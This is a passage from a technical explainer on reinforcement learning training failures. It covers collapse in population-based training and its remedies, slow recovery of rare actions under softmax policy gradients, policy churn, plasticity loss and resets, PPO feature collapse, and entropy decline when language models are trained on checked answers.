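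To separate the two kinds of collapse, Doulazmi and colleagues fixed every network's hyperparameters at their default values and let PBT copy only weights, which made hyperparameter collapse impossible. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, PBT then did better than 32 networks trained independently, so copying weights helped. Its performance on these two robots fell when it could also tune the hyperparameters, which points to hyperparameter collapse. Elsewhere, PBT did worse than the independent networks even with fixed hyperparameters, and the copying must have caused this.

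The Humanoid shows how the two can combine. In an experiment that ran for up to 3 billion steps, one PBT run stopped improving after 340 million. Doulazmi and colleagues attribute this to solutions such as running on one leg, which score well but are hard to leave. A robot that starts using its other leg will probably fall more often at first. To reach a better gait, its network must stay out of the bottom quarter until the new gait scores better. If that takes 20 million steps and selection happens every million, the network has to survive 20 rounds against copies that have perfected running on one leg. A low learning rate makes the change even slower.

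A larger population did not reliably help. Raising the number of networks from 32 to 80 greatly improved PBT on Hopper but was not enough on Walker2D. On the Humanoid, PBT did worse with 64 networks than with 32. With more networks, it is more likely that one of them quickly finds a high-scoring but limited gait, which then spreads to the rest. The advice to use at least 20 networks still holds, but adding many more addresses only the shortage of alternatives at the start.

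### Judging networks over a longer period

The simplest remedy is to select less often. With selection every 50 million steps, the lineage in the table above would need 300 million steps to take over, and a billion-step run would have only 20 rounds in which to cut the learning rate. Doulazmi and colleagues tried intervals of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. Most of the longer intervals beat random search, so selection was still useful. The best interval was 50 million steps for the Humanoid robot and 25 million for HalfCheetah. Longer intervals also slow early progress, because poor networks keep running until the next round.

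PB2, a variant of PBT, replaces the random factors with Bayesian optimisation, the same kind of search that helped the damaged robot choose its next gait. It also fell behind random search in the long run. PB2 is meant for populations smaller than 32, so this test did not show it at its best. Still, better guesses about the next learning rate can't help much if the wrong rate gets the higher score.

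Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, changed the score instead. Their method, FIRE PBT, assumes that if two networks perform equally well with similar hyperparameters, the one that is improving faster will end up better. It divides the population into groups. The greedy group runs ordinary PBT on the current score. Each of the other groups prepares weights for the next greedier one, and separate workers called evaluators measure how well it does this:

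1. An evaluator copies the weights of one network from the less greedy group and the hyperparameters of the best network in the next greedier group.
2. It trains with this combination and records the score at regular intervals.
3. The algorithm compares this curve with those of other evaluators, starting from the point where both curves reach the same score. The weights that lead to the higher score over the following stretch get the higher fitness.
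4. If the evaluator is improving significantly faster than the network whose hyperparameters it borrowed, that network takes over the evaluator's weights.

Suppose one evaluator starts at 60% accuracy and another at 64%. The first reaches 64% after 1,000 steps and 72% after another 2,000. The second, starting from 64%, reaches only 69% in 2,000 steps. FIRE PBT ranks the first evaluator's starting weights higher, whereas ordinary PBT would have ranked the second's higher. A network with a high learning rate can therefore survive despite its lower score if its weights improve quickly once the rate falls.

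Dalibard and Jaderberg tested this on ImageNet, a standard image-classification task, with 50 workers. They then trained new networks with the learning-rate schedules each method had found. Accuracy averaged 76.5% with FIRE PBT's schedules and 71.7% with those from ordinary PBT, which had started cutting the learning rate almost immediately. A hand-tuned schedule reached 76.6%. FIRE PBT also learned faster and scored higher than PBT and random search on two simulated robots, with three runs per method.

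FIRE PBT requires extra machinery, including evaluators, which made up 18 of the 50 workers in the ImageNet experiment. The ImageNet result also shows that a good manual schedule, where one exists, works well without this machinery. Doulazmi and colleagues consider the assumption about improvement rates strong, and they left FIRE PBT out of their comparison because it had no public implementation.

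Their own method, MF-PBT, measures long-term performance by waiting for it. It splits the 32 networks into four groups of eight, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. Within each group, copies of the top quarter replace the bottom quarter as usual. Networks in the third quarter can also give way to better ones from other groups, under rules that depend on where the newcomer comes from:

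- If it comes from a group that selects less often, it brings its weights and its hyperparameters. Its higher score suggests that the faster group has been too greedy.
- If it comes from a group that selects more often, it brings only its weights, and its new group's best network supplies the hyperparameters. This keeps out a learning rate that may already have collapsed.

After a billion steps, MF-PBT beat random search on all five robots, by between 6% and 36%. On Walker2D it scored 9,545 against random search's 7,005. It did worse when newcomers always brought their hyperparameters and when the groups exchanged nothing. MF-PBT at least matched the best single interval on each robot, so a designer doesn't have to find that interval first. The choice of intervals still had some effect, as a narrower spread did slightly better on Hopper and Walker2D and much worse on the Humanoid. All this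 evidence comes from simulated robots, one learning algorithm and two tuned hyperparameters.

Saving old networks and returning them to the population takes less compute, but it works only if the saved networks differ. Doulazmi and colleagues saved the 16 best networks found so far. This rescued Hopper runs whose performance had suddenly dropped, but on Humanoid the saved networks soon all came from the same limited solution. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) instead restarts a single small population to adjust the interval between hyperparameter changes, reusing information from earlier training.

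### What strong selection guarantees in theory

These results seem to conflict with a theorem that Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, proved about PBT. In their model, the chance of copying a network is proportional to e^(α × fitness), where α sets the selection pressure. If one network's fitness is 0.1 higher than another's, it is about 1.1 times as likely to leave a copy with α = 1, and 22,000 times as likely with α = 100. The theorem concerns the distance between the population's average hyperparameters and the best ones. For any tolerance, a large enough α ensures that

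distance² at time t ≤ e^(−t) × distance² at the start + (1 − e^(−t)) × tolerance / 2

One unit of time is the period in which the algorithm replaces each network once on average. If the average starts at a distance of 2 and the tolerance for the squared distance is 0.1, the population comes within that tolerance by time ln(2 × 4 / 0.1), or 4.4. So strong selection should find the best hyperparameters after a few rounds, but frequent selection led to poor results in the Brax runs. The theorem's assumptions must explain the discrepancy.

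The theorem assumes that the starting population covers the best hyperparameters. The Brax runs probably met this assumption well enough, since random search drew its values from the same ranges and reached 7,005 on Walker2D. The theorem also assumes an infinite population, in which no lineage can disappear. Every real population is finite, so diversity can collapse in ways the theorem doesn't cover. But if small population size had been the main problem, larger populations should have helped more consistently.

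The theorem also assumes a single best setting that stays the same. The hand-tuned schedule for ImageNet changes the learning rate during training, holding it high for 30 passes through the data and then dividing it by ten three times. The learning rate of the best MF-PBT network on the Humanoid also changed, rising briefly, then falling slowly, and finally falling fast. Borghi and colleagues expect that a population may have more than one possible end state when there are several best settings.

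The collapsing runs most clearly break the assumption that the weights reach equilibrium between selections. At equilibrium, a network's expected score depends only on its current hyperparameters, and further training doesn't change it. Random search on Walker2D more than doubled its score between 50 million and 1 billion steps, so its networks were far from equilibrium after one million steps, when PBT was already comparing networks.

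This changes which hyperparameters are best. If every network could train until it settled, slow learning would do no harm, and noise in the updates would only scatter the weights around the best solution. In a simple test problem that Borghi and colleagues use, the best noise level is zero, and the population converges towards it. In a real network, the weights would barely change if the learning rate fell that close to zero. The theorem and hyperparameter collapse can therefore describe the same movement towards low rates, which is harmless only if the weights are already near a good solution.

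The experiments fit this reading. On the simple problem, the population followed the theory more closely with more training steps between selections. In CartPole, where a network learns to balance a pole on a moving cart, the best settings gathered in one region after 30 rounds. That task is easy and the population had 500 networks, so this experiment came closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions than the one on Walker2D. The theorem supports strong selection only after networks have trained long enough for their performance to reflect their hyperparameters.

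### PBT with eight language models

Long intervals take a lot of compute when every network is a language model. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained populations of only eight models on puzzles, reasoning problems and tasks that require software tools, with rewards from automatic checks of the answers. Under the truncation rule above, a leading lineage would fill a population of eight in four rounds. Xu and colleagues therefore made replacement harder. Their method considers only models in the bottom quarter and measures how far each trails the best. If the gap is small, the model is left unchanged. If the gap is larger, the model's hyperparameters change but it keeps its weights. It receives another model's weights only if the gap exceeds a second, higher threshold.

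The thresholds also guard against noise, because the tests that guide selection are short. One has 55 tasks, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points. The method compares models after equal running time, because some settings make a training step take far longer than others and comparing each model's latest version would favour those that had used more computation.

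On all four sets of tasks, the population's average score was higher than that of eight independent runs with the same computing budget. On the puzzles, when both started from a poor configuration, the independent runs lost their early gains while the population kept improving. These results suggest that PBT can work with fewer than ten networks if it copies sparingly.

This comparison is easier for PBT to win than the one in Brax, however. The eight independent runs all used the same configuration, so none of them could find a better one, whereas random search would have tried eight. Comparing averages also favours PBT, because replacing the weakest models raises the mean even if the best model doesn't improve. A developer who will deploy one model should compare the best model from each method, and should repeat the whole PBT run several times, because the eight models in a population copy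 each other and so count as a single experiment.

### Settings to choose and signals to log

PBT is a reasonable default for a short run, since after 50 million steps it was ahead of random search or close to it on most of the Brax robots. For a long run, the designer should first find out how long a change takes to show its real effect. The designer can measure this in a small trial by training several copies of a partly trained network at the original learning rate and several at half that rate until their ranking stops changing. In the earlier example, the high-rate copy took the lead after 6.7 million steps, so the interval between selections should be at least 10 million. If the ranking is still changing when the trial budget runs out, it is safer to set the learning rate by a manual schedule and use PBT to tune something else.

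The other settings can start from values that have worked:

- 20 to 40 networks, or fewer if copying requires a clear gap in scores.
- Replacement of the bottom 20% or 25%, with enough episodes per score that the ranking isn't mostly luck.
- Perturbation factors that cancel, such as 0.8 and 1.25, and a lower limit on the learning rate.
- A control group, for example 8 networks out of 32, that trains with fixed random hyperparameters and takes no part in selection.

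The control group uses a quarter of the computation, but it is the most direct test for greediness because it gets the same training without selection. It is a small random search inside the run and serves much the same purpose as the slowest group in MF-PBT. The thresholds below are rules of thumb for a population of 32, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Signal to log | Expected without a problem | Warning | Response |
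|---|---|---|---|
| Number of original lineages left | Falls to one over roughly 80 rounds | One lineage within about ten rounds | Lengthen the interval and add networks from the control group |
| Cuts among the last ten learning-rate changes in the best network's ancestry | About five | Nine or ten (a 1% chance if selection has no preference) | Restore an earlier rate in some copies and lengthen the interval |
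| Median learning rate of the population | Falls gradually, if at all | Near the lower limit early in the run | Fix the rate or use a manual schedule |
| Best selected network against best control, on fresh episodes | Selected network ahead | Control ahead in two rounds running | Copy the control's weights and hyperparameters into the population |

If the scores have stopped rising, one more trial can show whether the collapse is in the hyperparameters or the weights. The designer gives a few copies of the best network their original learning rate and entropy cost, keeps them out of selection for several intervals, and checks whether they overtake the rest. If they do, the hyperparameters were holding the population back. If they return to the same behaviour and score, the weights are probably stuck in one solution, and the population needs networks from another lineage. The designer should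 save some of these early in the run, before copies of one network have replaced them.

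## Keeping a single reinforcement learner from collapsing

Population-based training can replace a network that has stopped improving with a copy of a better one, but a reinforcement learner that trains alone has no other network to copy. To keep improving, its policy must keep trying alternatives and its network must remain able to learn from the results, but either ability can decline while the reward is still rising.

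### How fast a better action spreads

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, and the better one has probability p and earns D more on average. Under the continuous replicator equation, with probabilities in place of population shares, each action's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the action's lead over the average reward. The better action leads the average by (1 − p) × D, which gives the two-type formula in Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*:

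replicator rate = p × (1 − p) × D

A softmax policy stores one adjustable number for each action, called a logit, and the gap between two logits determines the two probabilities. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that the exact policy gradient changes each logit by the action's probability times its lead over the average. The better action's logit therefore rises at a rate of p × (1 − p) × D, and the other falls at the same rate, so the gap widens at twice that rate. Each small increase in the gap raises p by p × (1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

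policy-gradient rate = 2 × p² × (1 − p)² × D

The table compares the two for D = 1 and a step size of 0.02.

| Probability of the better action | Replicator rate | Policy-gradient rate | Updates to reach 50%, replicator | Updates to reach 50%, policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.016 | 110 | 330 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0002 | 230 | 2,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 345 | 25,300 |

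This causes the fifty-fold difference at 1%. A larger step size can't correct it. At 50%, the two rates differ only by a factor of two, so a step size that was right for the rare action would be 25 times too large there.

With exact gradients, an action's probability falls as slowly as it rises, so an action that is worse by 1 also needs 2,700 updates to fall from 50% to 1%. Real learners can drop an action much faster because they estimate the gradient from a few sampled returns. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) points out that noise in these estimates can drive a policy onto bad actions. Recovering the good action is harder, because the learner must first try it. An action with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not being tried in 100 visits. Until it is tried, the baseline settles at the other action's reward, and the updates average to zero.

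With three or more actions, the best one can become less likely even under exact gradients, as *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) notes. Suppose three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0 and have probabilities of 1%, 69% and 30%. The second action's logit rises 50 times as fast as the first's, so the second action gains all the probability the third loses and some of the first's. The replicator equation would raise the best action's probability from the start. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a run that started from a bad policy and stayed near an inferior action for about 8 million iterations.

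Changing rewards cause the same trouble. Hennes and colleagues simulated a guessing game in which the learner wins a round by matching its opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner also had a useless third action that always lost. It saw the reward of every action in every round, so it had no need to explore. Even so, the policy gradient fell behind the best fixed choice by an amount that grew in proportion to the length of the game. For Hedge, an algorithm whose continuous form is the replicator equation, the shortfall stayed constant. By the time tails became the right answer, the policy gradient had made it rare. (A self-play learner that has stopped using an old strategy faces a similar delay when that strategy becomes useful again.)

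Hennes and colleagues propose removing the extra factor by applying each action's lead directly to its logit. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that this update has higher variance. If a learner samples an action 1% of the time, it has to multiply each result of that action by 100 to get the right average, so one lucky return can change the policy a lot. They propose a compromise between this update and the ordinary policy gradient. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) scales each part of the update by the product of the action's lead and how surprising the action was. In theory, the time to escape from a bad action then grows only with the logarithm of the initial imbalance, whereas the ordinary policy gradient can take exponentially long.

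### Policy entropy and the entropy bonus

A more common precaution is to stop actions from becoming so rare. Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

entropy = −(sum over all actions of probability × ln probability)

For two actions it is 0.69 at 50:50, 0.06 at 99:1, and zero if the policy always does the same thing. An entropy bonus adds the entropy, multiplied by a constant τ called the temperature, to the quantity that the learner maximises. In the two-action case this replaces D in the policy-gradient rate with

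D + τ × ln((1 − p) / p)

With D = 0.1, τ = 0.2 and p = 1%, the sum is 1.02, so the better action recovers ten times as fast as without the bonus. The added term would be just as large for a bad action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* compares a softmax update with an entropy term to the replicator equation with mutation, which also brings back rare types regardless of their value.

The bonus stops the policy from settling fully on the better action, whose probability levels off at 1 / (1 + e^(−D/τ)), where D is the reward difference and τ is the temperature. With τ = 0.2, this is 99.3% if the reward difference is 1, but only 62% if it is 0.1. The policy therefore keeps making mistakes, but mostly small ones. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* includes a version that lowers the temperature during training, which eliminates these mistakes by the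 end but also removes the protection against collapse. PBT can tune the temperature by short-term reward, which may lower it too soon.

An entropy bonus also weakens when an action is extremely rare, because the factor p² × (1 − p)² still multiplies it. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses a log barrier, which adds a multiple of every action's log-probability. The barrier's upward pull on an action's logit does not fade as that action's probability approaches zero.

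### One update changes many choices

So far, each situation had its own logits. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update meant for one also changes the policy in others. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured this in value-based agents, which estimate each action's value and usually take the action with the highest estimate. They trained two quite different agents on 15 Atari games and counted how often the preferred action changed after one update.

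Each update to DoubleDQN, which learned from batches of 32 experiences, changed the agent's preferred action in about 9% of situations. For R2D2, a larger agent with memory, the figure was about 6%. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change 10% of preferred actions, the median guess was 1,000. Over the roughly 10 million updates of a typical run, an agent changes its preferred action in each situation about a million times, and most of these changes cannot be improvements. In Pong, about 5% of choices still changed with every update after the agent had learned to play almost perfectly.

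Schaul and colleagues then removed possible causes one at a time, starting from partly trained agents. Churn stayed high whether they fixed the data or replaced the agent's moving value targets with actual returns. It fell sharply only when they froze the deep layers and trained only a linear model on top. It also fell with a learning rule that widens the gaps between action values, which suggests that many changes happen because two actions have nearly equal estimated values.

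Churn can also help an agent explore. Agents usually explore by taking a random action now and then, but on many games DoubleDQN learned well without any random actions because its preferred actions changed so often. To reduce churn, the experimenters had it choose actions with an older copy of the network, which they updated only every 120,000 frames. It then sometimes did worse even with random actions, and without them it failed on most games. However, updating the acting copy about every 1,000 gradient updates kept most of the benefit, so the agent needed much less churn than it normally had.

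*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how churn can compound in agents that learn both values and a policy. An unintended change in the value estimates alters the policy, which alters later value estimates. The paper proposes reducing the churn directly, but Schaul and colleagues' results suggest doing so only if the agent has another source of exploration.

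### Early experience and resets

Besides forgetting old skills, an agent's network can lose its plasticity, which is its ability to learn from new data. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that heavy training on early data can be enough to cause this loss. In one experiment, they trained soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores its experience in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of it, to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They let it collect only 100 steps of experience, updated it 100,000 times on those, and then resumed normal training, with one update per step. After almost a million further steps, it still had not recovered.

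The next experiment tested whether bad data or a bad network was to blame. SAC with nine updates per step performed poorly on the same task, but a newly initialised copy of the agent, given the same replay buffer, quickly approached the best possible performance. So the failing agent had collected adequate data but could no longer learn from it. SAC's standard entropy bonus evidently did not prevent this failure.

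The proposed remedy is to reset some or all of the network to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Each score below is an average over the middle half of the results, and is the best the method reached across several settings.

| Agent and tasks | What they reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
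| SAC, simulated robots | Everything, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through a camera | Last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

The improvements range from 26% to 34%, although the confidence intervals for SAC overlap. Resets helped most when the agents reused their data heavily. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance. They made no real difference on a task that SAC already learned reliably.

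Nikishin and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the replay buffer. If an agent samples evenly from everything it has collected, over a million steps it reuses an experience from step 1,000 about ten times as often as one from step 500,000. This uneven reuse can't be the whole explanation, because DrQ kept only its latest 100,000 steps and benefited just as much from resets. Emptying the buffer at each reset seriously harmed performance, since the reset agent then had no data to learn from.

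Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, support much of this. They trained SAC on three simulated robot tasks with controlled amounts of noise and found that plasticity fell most early in training. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as observation noise increased. But combining resets with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. In the hardest settings, the main problem was unstable value estimates rather than plasticity loss. The estimates became unstable because the agent trains them partly on its own estimates for later states.

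### Networks that stop learning

Plasticity can also fade slowly without a bad start. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained PPO to make a simulated ant walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse with each new one. With constant friction, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. These results are averages over 100 runs with changing friction and 30 with constant friction.

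Most units in the collapsed networks had become dormant. A unit with the common ReLU activation outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every observation, no gradient passes through the unit, and its incoming weights stop changing. The weights also grew larger on average, which can slow learning, and the remaining units increasingly duplicated one another.

Continual backpropagation replaces such units a few at a time. It gives each unit a utility, a running average of

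size of the unit's output × sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights

A unit with a typical output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.3 and −0.1 has a utility of 0.2, and a dormant unit has a utility of zero. At intervals, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest utility, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that it does not disturb the network. It then protects the new unit from replacement for a set number of updates, because its utility also starts at zero. Replacement is rare, at about one of 512 units every 200 updates in one experiment. Dohare and colleagues point out that this process is also variation and selection, acting on units instead of agents.

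With constant friction, PPO with continual backpropagation and a little L2 regularisation, which continually shrinks the weights towards zero, kept improving throughout the 50 million steps. Without L2 regularisation, the results of continual backpropagation depended heavily on the settings. L2 regularisation alone prevented the worst of the decline, but it left the weights so small that the policy could not strongly favour good actions.

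Dohare and colleagues also tested networks that received no reward. They trained an image classifier to tell apart one pair of object types after another, such as cats and houses, keeping the average difficulty of the pairs the same. Early in the sequence, it classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th pair, its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear model. Adam, the usual optimiser in deep reinforcement learning, made the loss of plasticity worse in a similar experiment with handwritten digits, where about 60% of units died.

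Later studies mostly confirm the effect but disagree about its mechanism. Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, find that before a network fails on a new task, the error surface has gone flat in most of the directions that matter, which makes gradient descent ineffective. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two separate causes for reinforcement learners, one of which is shrinking gradients, and proposes reweighting the training samples to counter it. If there are several causes, reviving dormant units may leave some of them untreated.

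### How PPO's limit on change fails

PPO can collapse, even though it should be hard to ruin with a few updates. It collects a batch of experience, makes several passes over it, and ignores any sample whose action has become more than a fraction ε more or less likely than when the batch began. With ε = 0.2, an action that starts at 50% stops receiving updates from its own samples once its probability falls below 40% or rises above 60%. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) investigated the causes of the collapse.

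The researchers trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five runs per setting, and varied the number of passes over each batch. They also measured the policy network's feature rank, which is the number of dimensions needed to describe 99% of the variation in the outputs of its last hidden layer (its features). Feature rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot settings (four robots, each with two types of unit). Performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots. The collapse came sooner with more passes, but it happened with any number of passes if training lasted long enough.

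The collapsed policies had high entropy. All the units in the last hidden layer had died, so the network produced the same nearly uniform distribution over actions for every observation. An entropy bonus cannot repair this, since the entropy is already high.

PPO's limit fails because it stops only a sample's own updates, while updates from other samples can still change that sample's probability. In a healthy network, different situations produce different features, and an update for one has little effect on another. Suppose the features have collapsed to a single number, which is 1 in situation X and 2 in situation Y. The same action has a probability of 50% in both and has done better than expected in both. Updates from X continue until the action reaches 60% there. By then, the shared weights have pushed it to 69% in Y, 38% above its starting point instead of the permitted 20%. This weakens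 the limit, and the larger changes that result can damage the features further.

Moalla and colleagues tested this explanation with proximal feature optimization (PFO), which penalizes changes to the inputs of the hidden units during each batch. PFO raised the feature rank and reduced violations of PPO's limit. On two games where PPO had collapsed, none of the 15 runs with PFO did. Clearing Adam's memory of past gradients after every batch improved the features in the Atari games but did not reliably prevent collapse.

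Sharing hidden layers between the policy and the value estimates helped in games with frequent rewards but destroyed performance in Gravitar, where rewards are sparse. When Moalla and colleagues hid 90% of the rewards in a game where sharing had helped, sharing became harmful there too. All their networks were fairly small and had no normalisation layers, so larger modern networks may behave differently.

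### What selection contributes

These failures all end in an agent that no longer improves, but they have different causes. The slow recovery of rare actions comes from selection itself. It occurs with a handful of stored numbers, exact gradients and fixed rewards, so neither networks nor changing data can explain it. Dohare and colleagues' image classifier lost its plasticity without a policy or a reward, so changing data and ordinary gradient training are enough to cause that loss. Churn persisted on fixed data with fixed targets, which points to the deep network as the cause.

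In reinforcement learning, selection can also act through the data. In the constant-friction experiment, the floor stayed the same, but every change in the ant's gait changed what it observed next. Strong selection that alters behaviour quickly could therefore speed up the loss of plasticity. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) find that in PPO with continuous actions, the standard deviation of the policy's random variation significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses. This standard deviation also sets the policy's entropy, which is another reason not to treat the two problems as independent.

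Heavy optimisation clearly contributes to collapse, but it differs from strong selection. Nikishin and colleagues increased the number of updates per step, and Moalla and colleagues increased the number of passes per batch. Both changes make a network fit the same experience more closely, but neither gives more weight to differences in reward. Neither group varied the strength of selection while keeping the data and the number of updates fixed, so the evidence does not show how much it would help to weaken selection.

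When an agent stalls, an engineer with its replay buffer can find the cause by repeating Nikishin and colleagues' second experiment, which trains a newly initialised network on the agent's data. If the new network learns well, the old one has lost plasticity. If the new network stalls too, the data may lack good actions, and the engineer should look at exploration first.

### What each remedy prevents and costs

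| Remedy | Helps to prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Loss of rarely chosen actions | The policy keeps taking some worse actions |
| PPO's limit on policy change | Large jumps after one batch | Slower recovery of rare actions, and little protection once features collapse |
| PFO | Collapse of the features | Another setting to tune, and slower change in the features |
| Resets | Lasting damage from early data | A drop in performance after every reset |
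| Continual backpropagation | Build-up of dormant units | Several new settings |
| L2 regularisation | Growth of the weights | A policy that cannot commit if the weights get too small |
| Replay of old data | Loss of earlier evidence and skills | Memory, and overfitting if the agent reuses the data too often |

PPO's clipping can work against an entropy bonus by slowing the rise of unlikely actions. With ε = 0.2, if an action has a probability of 1%, its samples can raise that to only 1.2% in one batch, so the action needs at least 22 batches to reach 50%, however good it is.

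Resets work well for agents with a replay buffer but poorly for PPO, which discards its data after each batch. Nikishin and colleagues mention an existing alternative for agents like PPO, in which a new network first learns to imitate the old one. The drop in performance after a reset is harmless in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a physical robot at work. Training the new weights on stored data before the robot moves again would shorten the drop.

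Combining remedies can make things worse, as Bordne and Biedenkapp found with resets and layer normalisation, so it is safer to add them one at a time. Reducing the number of updates per step or passes per batch is a sensible first remedy to try because it needs no new algorithm, but it slows learning, and in Moalla and colleagues' runs it only postponed the collapse. If dormant units or growing weights remain a problem, a small amount of L2 regularisation is the next simplest option.

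### Signals that come before the fall

Average reward often drops too late to serve as a warning, because a collapsed network may be unable to recover. In Moalla and colleagues' experiments, the inputs to the last hidden layer grew steadily in every task, including those where performance held up, so this growth is an early sign of collapse but not a specific one. Feature rank fell later. The most extreme violations of PPO's limit came around the time of collapse, when the gain in PPO's objective from each batch was also shrinking towards zero.

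| Signal | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Entropy in individual situations | Falls close to zero while reward is still mediocre |
| Difference in action probabilities between situations | Shrinks while entropy stays high |
| Inputs to the last hidden layer, and average weight size | Keep growing after reward has levelled off |
| Dormant units | Their share rises steadily |
| Feature rank | Falls sharply, and to single digits on Atari |
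| Changes in action probability within one batch | Go far beyond PPO's limit |

Average entropy can hide the problem in the second row. A policy that turns a robot left 90% of the time at one bend and 10% of the time at another has an average entropy of 0.33. A collapsed policy that turns it left half the time at both bends has an average entropy of 0.69, so it looks more exploratory. A simple check is to average the action probabilities over many situations, calculate the entropy of that average and subtract the average entropy. The result is 0.37 for the first policy and zero for the collapsed one.

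None of these thresholds is universal. A low feature rank can be appropriate for a simple task, and the single-digit level may reflect the number of actions in Atari games. Networks can also lose plasticity without the usual signs. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced plasticity further, although dormant units, weight size and rank were similar with and without it.

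A more direct test measures whether the network can still learn. At regular intervals, the engineer copies it and trains the copy for a fixed number of steps to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network on a fixed set of observations. If the copy's error after training rises from one checkpoint to the next, plasticity is falling. Moalla and colleagues saw this error rise sharply around the time the feature rank collapsed. If the error starts to rise, the engineer should return to an earlier checkpoint and change the training from there, because further training is unlikely to repair the damaged network.

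## Language-model agents under reinforcement learning and self-modification

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and a complete answer is an episode. The model can lose variety and stop improving, as game-playing agents and simulated robots do. But it starts with a policy, learned from pre-training on large amounts of text, that already solves some of its training problems, so the outcome depends heavily on what the model already does occasionally.

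### One update on checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. It needs no learned reward model, which avoids the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, though the check itself can still have loopholes. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, describe how this works with GRPO:

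1. Sample several answers to the same problem from the current model.
2. Score each answer 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Make every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage, and less likely in answers with a negative one.

With eight answers per problem, the advantages are:

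| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The eight answers act like a small population in which only differences between members matter. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, however close some came. As in the simplest version of REINFORCE, every token in an answer gets the same credit, whether or not it helped.

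### How fast entropy falls

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. They used no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in policy entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and 93%.

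Performance on validation problems followed entropy closely:

performance = b − a × e^entropy

Here a and b are positive constants for a given model and data set. With invented values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, a model with an entropy of 1 solves 33% of the problems. Reducing its entropy to 0.5 raises this to 44%, and reducing it to zero raises it to the ceiling, b − a, which is 50%. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200 with an average error of about 1 percentage point.

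The close fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the improvement. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, and a formula with two adjustable constants can relate many pairs of such curves. Cui and colleagues note that studies with other models, or with data from other policies, found different patterns. When they artificially kept entropy from falling, its level was no longer clearly related to performance. The ceiling is therefore best read as a forecast for one training recipe, and a different recipe may exceed it.

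Their explanation of the fall is more general. For a softmax policy with a separate logit for each action, one small policy-gradient update changes the entropy by approximately

−step size × covariance of (log-probability, probability × advantage)

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If the likely token has the higher advantage and an update raises it to 95%, entropy falls to 0.20. If the unlikely token has the higher advantage and rises to 15%, entropy increases to 0.42. A pre-trained model's most likely tokens tend to lead to correct answers, so the first case is more common and entropy falls. A few tokens have a much larger effect than the rest. In the first step of training a 7-billion-parameter model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

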